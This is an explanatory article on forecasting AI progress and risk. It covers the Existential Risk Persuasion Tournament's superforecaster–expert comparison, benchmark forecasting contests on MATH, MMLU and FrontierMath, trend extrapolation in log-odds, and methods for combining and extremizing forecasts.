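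The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts reverse these two figures, but the organizers' breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general. The XPT's findings about AI experts therefore come from at most 32 people.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

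1. Participants made their own forecasts alone.
2. They joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate and revision.
4. Everyone saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams and could revise once more.

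The tournament had 59 questions, many with several deadlines. FRI later counted 172, apparently by treating each deadline as a separate question. Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the questions.

The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but this method cannot work for human extinction. Nobody can collect a prize if extinction happens. If it doesn't, the scores barely differ, since someone who gave extinction a 3% chance would get a Brier score of 0.0009 and someone who gave it 0.4% would get 0.000016. FRI therefore also paid for written explanations that persuaded other participants, and used "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say.

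Reciprocal scoring assumes that the easiest way to predict the answer of careful, well-informed forecasters is to work out the right one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarizes a 2021 test by Karger and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against the true answers, or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than no reward and did not do significantly worse than ordinary scoring. People under the two scoring methods spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. But the experiment used questions with known answers. On questions about 2100, reciprocal scoring could reward forecasters for repeating a mistaken belief if the whole group shares it.

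### Why so few people changed their minds

Experts and superforecasters were still far apart at the end of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. The median estimates for human extinction were 6% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI, where Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts gave a 3% chance of extinction and superforecasters gave about 0.4%.

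The two groups disagreed mostly about events that had never happened. Their forecasts were closer on questions with good historical data. For example, both groups predicted about as many declarations of international health emergencies as the past rate suggested, and they gave similar forecasts of global warming.

FRI found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

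Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organizers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few causes of the disagreement, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

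Others said that effort declined. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months, and the organizers no longer required them to post. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by then. Another thought the subjects were too complicated for written comment threads and had wanted to set up calls.

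In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a smaller group. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that it recruited 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, gives the skeptics' estimate of the risk by 2100 as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly moved.

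Karger concludes that poor engagement does not explain the disagreement. The follow-up makes that explanation less likely, but FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, and they may have been harder to persuade than typical panel members. A better discussion might still have changed the minds of people with weaker views.

The follow-up also showed why waiting for evidence may not help much. FRI looked for short-term questions whose answers would bring the two groups together. The answer to the best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap by 2030. Much of the disagreement was about when things might go wrong. Over the next 1,000 years, the skeptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

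Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People who expect to be scored soon have a reason to look for evidence against their own views, but when the answer is decades away, they can look for supporting evidence without risking embarrassment. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this pattern, since their forecasts were extreme only for the distant future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. But this evidence comes from only one side of the debate, and the same pattern would appear if these believers sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after many years.

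### Who was more accurate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (September 2025) reports accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, which covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

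Superforecasters and domain experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A score that low would rank at about the 3rd percentile.

But individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two rules that required no judgment, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Arb had been 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. Even the median forecast of XPT participants, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not beat trend extrapolation. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

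Neither description fits the AI questions. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
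| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In all four cases, AI did better than either group expected. The experts gave the actual outcomes between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but always less than 50%.

The cost of training AI systems also rose faster than superforecasters expected. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leaked estimate of $63 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

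Superforecasters and experts in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so the tournament doesn't show that either group is too pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times as high, and the experts' was 60 times as high.

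Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their overall tie with superforecasters partly reflects these opposite results, so it is weak evidence about who would do better on questions only about AI. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was right. Alternatively, the AI experts may have known something useful that the superforecasters did not. The XPT results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, especially since the tournament had only nine climate experts.

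### Weaknesses of the comparison

Four AI outcomes are not much evidence, especially as the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them.

The experts' advantage on AI also looks smaller in other data from the tournament. Astral Codex Ten quotes the original XPT report as finding little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by 2030. Both results can be true, because two people can give the same median score while one gives a 10% chance to a much higher score and the other gives it 25%. If the much higher score occurs, the second person's forecast was better. The two results also involve different deadlines.

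The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many effective altruists consider AI a serious threat to humanity. One reader of FRI's announcement also noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually open to dramatic predictions. A different panel of experts might have forecast less AI progress and been less accurate.

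The experts may also have known less about AI than their title suggests. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. If that was typical, the XPT's results understate what active machine learning researchers could add. Complaints about low effort apply to both groups. Some participants recalled teams in which only about a third of members joined the discussion, and forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

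Even the overall tie is uncertain. With 80 people in one group and 89 in the other, the standard error of the difference between their average scores would be about 0.15 standard deviations. By this rough calculation, the result would be compatible with a true difference of nearly half a standard deviation, which is much larger than the observed gap but far smaller than the gap between either group and the public.

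That gap reflects more than talent. XPT participants received training and payment, worked in teams and spent dozens of hours on the questions. Only an experiment that gave members of the public the same time and help could show how much of the gap would remain. Training and teamwork helped forecasters in the IARPA tournament, but its volunteers were not typical members of the public either.

### Assembling a panel

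For questions about AI capabilities, a panel needs people who know the field. They should not all be famous researchers, because nothing in the XPT shows that seniority makes someone a good forecaster. Arb suggested recruiting competent machine learning professionals who are excited about forecasting. It gave only a 33% chance that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly would be enough to match the best forecasters.

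Superforecasters still belong on the panel. They matched experts across the 38 questions, and their forecasts of climate technology were less inflated than the specialists'. They are especially useful on questions that depend on governments, companies or public reactions as well as technical progress. Hatch argues for combining the two groups wherever possible, and the evidence so far gives no good reason to exclude either.

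The organizer should test everyone on AI questions that resolve within a few months, and keep the people who do well or give their forecasts more weight. A superforecaster's rank from a geopolitical tournament is a reason to invite them, but it does not show how well they understand AI. Members of the public can take the same test. Forecasts from untested members of the public show what the public expects, but they are a poor guide to what will happen.

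The tournament's problems with effort are easier to fix. An organizer can give a panel ten questions instead of 59 and assign people to the ones they know something about. One participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging than a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The organizer can also pay people partly for taking part in later discussions, since interest in the XPT had faded by that stage. The organizer should enter a no-change forecast and a trend forecast alongside the human ones, because both take almost no work and the XPT's individual forecasters could not beat them.

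If the groups still disagree after discussion, the organizer should publish their forecasts separately. Clancy used the XPT to study whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. He estimated that the annual extinction risk implied by the experts' answers was 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is not worth the risk if humanity's future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare, based on the experts' numbers. The future would have to be worth vastly more for the superforecasters' numbers to give the same result. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but a reader who trusts the experts can use the same model and reach the opposite conclusion.

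## Making the estimate from base rates, trends and knowledge of the field

A new AI benchmark has no history of its own from which to take a base rate, so forecasters have looked up how quickly scores rose on similar benchmarks, continued the trend in past scores, or listed the improvements that researchers are likely to make and estimated what each would add.

### Three ways to reach a number

In August 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark of contest problems was 6.9%. Suppose a forecaster wanted to predict the best score at the end of June 2022.

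A forecaster could estimate a base rate from the early history of other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A proper base rate would need many benchmarks, including those on which scores hardly moved, which people tend to remember less than the ones AI mastered quickly. But looking up even a few such histories would have given a forecaster reason to take seriously the possibility of a large jump on MATH.

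Extrapolating a trend requires several past scores. In 2021 the MATH benchmark was so new that researchers had tested few models on it besides GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Even with a longer record, the forecaster must decide where the trend begins and whether to measure it in percentage points or on some other scale.

The last method requires knowledge of the field. The forecaster lists changes that researchers might make, such as building a larger model, training it on more mathematics, or getting it to work through problems in smaller steps. The forecaster then estimates how many points each change would add and how likely it is to happen in time. A change that would add 6 points and has an 80% chance of happening adds 4.8 points to the expected score. With this method, forecasters can predict a jump before it appears in any trend, but their estimate includes only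 the improvements they have thought of.

### Steinhardt's contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark his group had created. He ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four yearly deadlines, with larger payouts for the later ones. Four of the questions were about benchmarks.

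For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions. The best actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. The forecasters had also given probabilities for the whole range of possible scores, and they had put almost no probability on scores this high.

The forecasters made smaller errors on two computer vision benchmarks than on the two tests of language models. Scores rose somewhat faster than they expected on Something Something v2, a test of recognizing actions in videos. Scores rose somewhat more slowly than expected on a version of CIFAR-10 that uses images altered to fool the system.

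The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The best score on a new benchmark can stay flat for most of a year and then jump when a single paper comes out. Even a good forecaster may therefore miss the exact figure, but these forecasters were wrong to give a large jump almost no chance.

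This was partly because Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and later judged the AI Digest survey, wondered in his notes why the limit was so low. He thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

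Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Their software did not limit how much uncertainty they could express. The score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had thought AI was unlikely to do so well even four years later. Better software and higher pay would not have prevented the surprise.

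Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have been even further off. He had considered the Hypermind forecasts bold himself, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because models could not come close to solving it. But none of these researchers had recorded a forecast, so nobody could check whether he was right. So Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year.

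### The second round

By June 30, 2023, the best qualifying score on MATH had risen to 69.6%. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast from July 2022, so he had expected slightly more progress. On MMLU the result was at his 66th percentile, so he had expected slightly less. He ranked the forecasters in this order:

1. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. AI experts in the XPT
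3. Superforecasters in the XPT
4. Hypermind's forecasters

The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own work. He could not score the XPT groups directly, because that tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he used newer Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual results. A result should exceed a good forecaster's 95th percentile only 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts, the figures were 15% and 30%. The experts' forecasts did turn out to be closer to the actual results on both benchmarks.

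Some forecasts differed because some forecasters hadn't seen a recent paper. Minerva's result appeared just before the first XPT forecasts were due. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's existing score. They raised their forecasts in the later stages. The experts may have led early on because they heard about the result sooner, rather than because they understood it better.

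Hypermind's forecasters had less excuse for their MMLU forecast, because their round closed a month after Steinhardt published his predictions. Their median was 72.5%, though Steinhardt had calculated that combining Minerva with Chinchilla, another published model, would already give about 74.2%. The actual result was far outside their range. On MATH, they did better than Metaculus because their range was narrower and included the actual result.

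Hypermind may also have come last for other reasons. The contest had been open since 2021, and one reader wondered whether the combined forecast included old entries that nobody had updated. A person who had entered both Hypermind and the XPT suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that its chart of current scores kept their forecasts too close to those scores. Knowledge of the field can also include inside information, which no forecasting method can replace. The same person had skipped the XPT's MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

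### What Steinhardt's list missed

Steinhardt looked at overall trends on MATH and also listed specific ways the score might rise. He thought a larger model would add about 6 points. He also considered more training on mathematics, better step-by-step reasoning, and a better way to choose among a model's answers than taking the most common one. He could easily imagine these improvements adding 14 points in total, which would have brought the score to about 64%. The actual gain was about 19 points.

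The GPT-4 version that set the new record was probably larger than Minerva. OpenAI had also trained it to write its solutions in separate steps, which Steinhardt guessed added around 8 points. Both sources of improvement were on his list, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also learn from more general text. He also hadn't considered that a new model could be worse off than the previous one in some respects. OpenAI trained this one on much less mathematical text, 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

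Steinhardt had also expected only some of the improvements to happen, but most of them did. The exception was a better way to choose among answers. OpenAI had developed one that added about 10 points, but the contest's rules disqualified that score because of the data used in training. On MMLU, he had expected gains from better step-by-step prompting. Such techniques existed, but nobody had published an MMLU score using them, so they could not affect how the question resolved.

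The list alone would have been about 5 points too low, while his full forecast, which also used trends, was slightly too high. This is a good reason to use both methods. A forecaster who relies on a list should add something for improvements that are not on it.

Expertise can also make a forecast too optimistic. Epoch AI's reviewer expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. The reviewer thought even 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half were at graduate level, so a model that could do graduate mathematics should solve roughly three quarters of them. The best score was 40.7%, and the levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

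### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey had no prizes like Hypermind's, and anyone could take part. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and responses from 421 people remained after the organizers filtered them. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

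The table compares their median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the model's starting code, and 1 matches a strong human solution. The last column shows how many respondents' 80% intervals (the ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result) included the result.

| Question | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that included the result |
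|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The median forecasts were very close on two benchmarks and within about 13 points on two more. They were 20 points too low on Cybench and about half the true figure for revenue. On average, 77% of the intervals included the result, so they were about as wide as they should have been. The OSWorld figure may date from before the survey's answer changed. Only about a third of respondents gave usable intervals, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

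These amateurs did much better than Hypermind's paid forecasters did in 2022. The survey's short horizon does not explain the difference, because its deadline was almost a year away, while Steinhardt's first deadline was nine months after his contest closed.

Giving respondents baseline scores probably helped, because they did not have to search for recent papers. But Hypermind had also shown current scores, and the survey's baseline for Cybench was too low. The survey gave 35% because its organizers did not know that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

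Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much a new baseline can matter. Before o3, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, and o3 exceeded that forecast before the end of 2024. The overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because forecasts made before o3 were too low and those made after it were too high.

It is harder to say how much interest in the field helped, partly because the survey had no comparison group of people without an interest in AI. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Those are impressive results, but colleagues who did badly had less reason to share their names. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. As with the AI experts in the XPT, the respondents' success may reflect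 optimism as much as knowledge.

Even this group was too cautious overall. Its median was too low on five of the six questions, though only slightly on two of them. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. But her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was too low.

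The median forecaster overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Many argued that models would not help experts invent new threats. That seems to have been right, but OpenAI's criteria also covered help for people with basic training.

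### Extrapolating FrontierMath in log-odds

Extending a benchmark trend as a straight line in percentage points works badly, because the line eventually passes 100%. On FrontierMath, for example, the score rose 38.7 points, from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Another year and a half at that rate would bring it to about 100%.

Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. A step of a given size in log-odds covers more percentage points near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

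The calculation for September 2026, nine months after the end of 2025, has three steps:

1. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and 40.7% has log-odds of −0.38. The gain over the year was 3.52.
2. Nine months at the same rate adds three quarters of that, or 2.64, which gives −0.38 + 2.64 = 2.26.
3. To convert back to a percentage, calculate 1/(1 + *e*^−2.26), which is about 91%.

The other starting point is o3's 24%, which OpenAI announced in the same month. The log-odds of 24% are −1.15, so the gain over the year was only 0.78, and nine more months would bring the score to about 55%. The two forecasts differ by 36 points, even though they use the same end point, method and dates. No formula can settle which starting point to use. Starting from 2% assumes that there will be more jumps like o3, while starting from 24% treats o3 as a one-time event.

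Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panelist, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score in September 2026 was 94%. The scores do not all come from the same problems, so this is not clear evidence that 2% was the right place to start.

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) says the 2025 scores used a version of the 290 private problems dated February 28, 2025, which is later than both starting scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports a much larger change on June 12, 2026, when a new version fixed errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. In the three tiers of the original benchmark, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. The 40.7% comes from the old problems and the 94% from the corrected ones.

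Correcting the problems raised scores a lot. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025, scores 67% on the corrected problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. If that represents the best AI at the end of 2025, scores on the old problems were only about 61% as high as they should have been. Multiplying the old scores by 1.65 roughly corrects them, assuming the errors affected all models in the same proportion.

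The table repeats the extrapolation with this adjustment. It adds another starting point, Epoch AI's own best score of 18.7% for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Starting point | Forecast for September 2026 from old scores | Forecast from adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, best score before o3 | 91% | 98% |
| 24%, OpenAI's own test of o3 | 55% | 83% |
| 18.7%, Epoch AI's test of o3 | 70% | 92% |

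After the adjustment, the first two forecasts differ by 15 points instead of 36, and the true score lies between them. The forecast of 91% from the old scores was close to 94% mostly by coincidence, because the faulty problems probably made such a high score impossible on the old version. The third starting point gives the most accurate forecast, perhaps because Epoch AI ran the tests at both ends of the trend. But nobody could have made the adjusted forecasts at the end of 2025, because the size of the errors was still unknown.

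Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 50% on the old problems alone. The trend from 2% would have reached 50% in early February, and the trend from 24% in late June, so progress was again between the two trends.

The errors also affected forecasts based on close study of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times to see how many it would solve at least once. If a model can sometimes solve a problem, a later model can probably solve it reliably. This is a sensible way to look beyond the trend, but a model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose official answer is wrong, however many times it tries, so some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably faulty.

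### Choosing which trend to continue

Forecasters can depend less on any one benchmark by extending a trend across many. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose steadily by 14 points a year after the release in September 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster.

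Even with a smoother measure, a forecaster has to decide whether a recent change in speed will last. Todd says that in early 2025 he often chose a figure halfway between the slower trend and the faster one, and that progress then followed the faster trend. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it passed that level within months. He says he also made the mistake of thinking in percentage points, which made the early gains on hard benchmarks look smaller than they were.

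Cotra used the faster trend for her 2026 forecasts. When she made them in January, the best score on the index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of the year. She calculated that this meant about 85% on FrontierMath, but lowered that figure to perhaps 80% because progress tends to slow near the ceiling. By November the best index score was 173, so continuing the recent trend had worked fairly well, though the forecast was a little low.

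Her forecasts for software engineering held up less well. Within two months, she wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that they already looked much too conservative. She also predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $110 billion in December 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on January 25. The full results won't be known until the year ends, but one question already has a likely answer. It asks for the best score by December 31 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a separate set of about 50 even harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. In the spring, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market that copies the question, thought a score between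 60% and 80% was most likely and gave only a 4% chance to 90% or more.

The traders made their forecasts before Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Under the survey's rules, an updated version of comparable difficulty will decide the answer, so anyone forecasting the score was also forecasting whether the test would change.

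## Combining many forecasts into one

After a panel's members give their estimates, the organizer usually wants a single forecast. AI Digest and FRI mostly report the median. The Good Judgment Project used a more elaborate formula, which probably accounts for much of its lead over the intelligence analysts. Whether a similar formula would improve forecasts about AI depends on the kind of errors forecasters make.

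### Why the average beats most individuals

Suppose three people predict that a benchmark score will be 10%, 20% and 30%, and the actual score is 50%. Their squared errors are 1,600, 900 and 400, with an average of 967. The average of their forecasts is 20%, which has a squared error of only 900. The difference of 67 is the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean: (100 + 0 + 100)/3. The same relationship holds for any set of forecasts:

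squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

Since the spread is never negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Individual members can still beat the average forecast, as the person who said 30% did in this example.

If the actual score had been 22%, the average squared error would have been 71 and the spread would still have been 67, so the squared error of the averaged forecast would have been only 4. Averaging would have removed 94% of the squared error because the forecasts fall on both sides of 22%. It removes only 7% when the score is 50%, because all three forecasts were too low.

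Adding forecasters does not remove an error they all share. If every forecast contains the same error *b*, plus independent scatter with variance *s*², the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Adding people reduces only the second term, and most of that reduction comes from the first few. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the averaged forecasts of ten teams of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 in the last season of the IARPA tournament. Averaging only two teams, or 24 to 28 people, gave a slightly worse score of about 0.088.

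### Mean, median and average log-odds

Suppose three people put the chance that an AI system will pass some test this year at 2%, 10% and 30%. The mean is 14% and the median is 10%. A third method converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 9%.

The methods differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the most skeptical person lowers their forecast from 2% to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 13.4% and the median stays at 10%, but the log-odds average falls to 3.5%. This sensitivity is useful if the skeptic knows something and harmful if they are overconfident. The log-odds method also fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, because the log-odds of those forecasts are infinite.

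The mean has a different weakness, which is that it tends to be too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that this happens because errors near the ends of the probability scale are lopsided. If the best forecast from all the available evidence is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. The median avoids this bias if people are equally likely to be too high or too low, although in a small crowd it depends heavily on who happens to take part.

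### Giving some forecasts more weight

Old forecasts lose value as news arrives. In one analysis of the tournament's first year, Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day that passed without an update, so a week-old forecast had less than 3% of the weight of a new one. A forecast's age matters less in a survey that everyone answers at about the same time, unless major news like the o3 announcement arrives partway through.

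An organizer can also give more weight to forecasters who seem more skilled. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) tried weights based on tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge, but these weights helped less than anything else added to the formula. Self-ratings of expertise helped only marginally, because people were poor at judging how much they knew relative to others.

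Past accuracy was a better guide. By the fourth season, the project's formula gave the most accurate person in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster. The researchers could do this because they had scored people on many questions.

### Extremizing

Of the steps that Ungar and colleagues tested, the most helpful was extremizing, which moves the combined forecast away from 50%. The usual formula is

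*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

where *p* is the combined probability and *a* sets the strength. It is equivalent to multiplying the log-odds by *a*. A value of 1 changes nothing, a larger value moves the forecast toward 0% or 100%, and a smaller one moves it toward 50%.

Extremizing corrects for the lopsided errors in the mean, but Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that it also improved the median. They attribute this improvement to each forecaster having only part of the evidence. A sensible person in that position gives a cautious probability, such as 60%. If several people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them.

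For example, suppose an event starts at 50%, and each of five people has one independent clue that raises it to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Together, the five clues give odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. The formula gives the same answer with *a* = 5. But if all five people read the same article, they have only one clue between them, and the right answer is 60%. The five forecasts are the same in both cases, so the organizer has to know something about where they came from.

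How much to correct a combined forecast for missing evidence also depends on the type of question. Ungar and colleagues note that specialists can hardly do better than newspaper readers at predicting exchange rates, so little evidence is missing. If an election is rigged, however, someone already knows the result, so the forecasters may be missing important evidence.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula with one adjustable parameter, based on a simple model of how people estimate probabilities. The formula beat several common methods at combining forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events.

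Baron and colleagues calculated the best value of *a* for 80 first-year questions with two possible answers. For the mean forecast, the best value was 2.43 among people who rated themselves more expert on the question and 3.08 among the rest, and extremizing reduced the Brier score by 21% and 29% respectively. For the median, the best values were 1.78 and 2.34, and the reductions were 9% and 17%. The lower values for the more expert group and for the median fit the theory, since people who know more should have less missing evidence to correct for, and the median should not need the correction for lopsided errors.

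However, the researchers chose these values after seeing the answers. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such forecasts worse, so the true benefit was probably smaller.

### What the full formula added, and how markets compared

The fourth season is a fairer test, because the researchers set the formula using only the three earlier seasons. They used an *a* of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, compared with 3 to 4 in Ungar and colleagues' first-year work. One likely reason for the lower values is that team members share evidence, so each is missing less of it.

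The table shows Brier scores on 136 questions, again on the 0-to-1 scale. "Polls" here means asking team members for probabilities directly.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Polls, simple average | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Polls, full formula | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Prediction market | 0.108 | 0.087 |

Favoring recent forecasts, weighting them and extremizing the result together improved the score by 11% for ordinary forecasters and 6% for superforecasters. Choosing better forecasters helped more. A simple average of forecasts from 139 superforecasters beat the full formula applied to forecasts from 430 ordinary forecasters.

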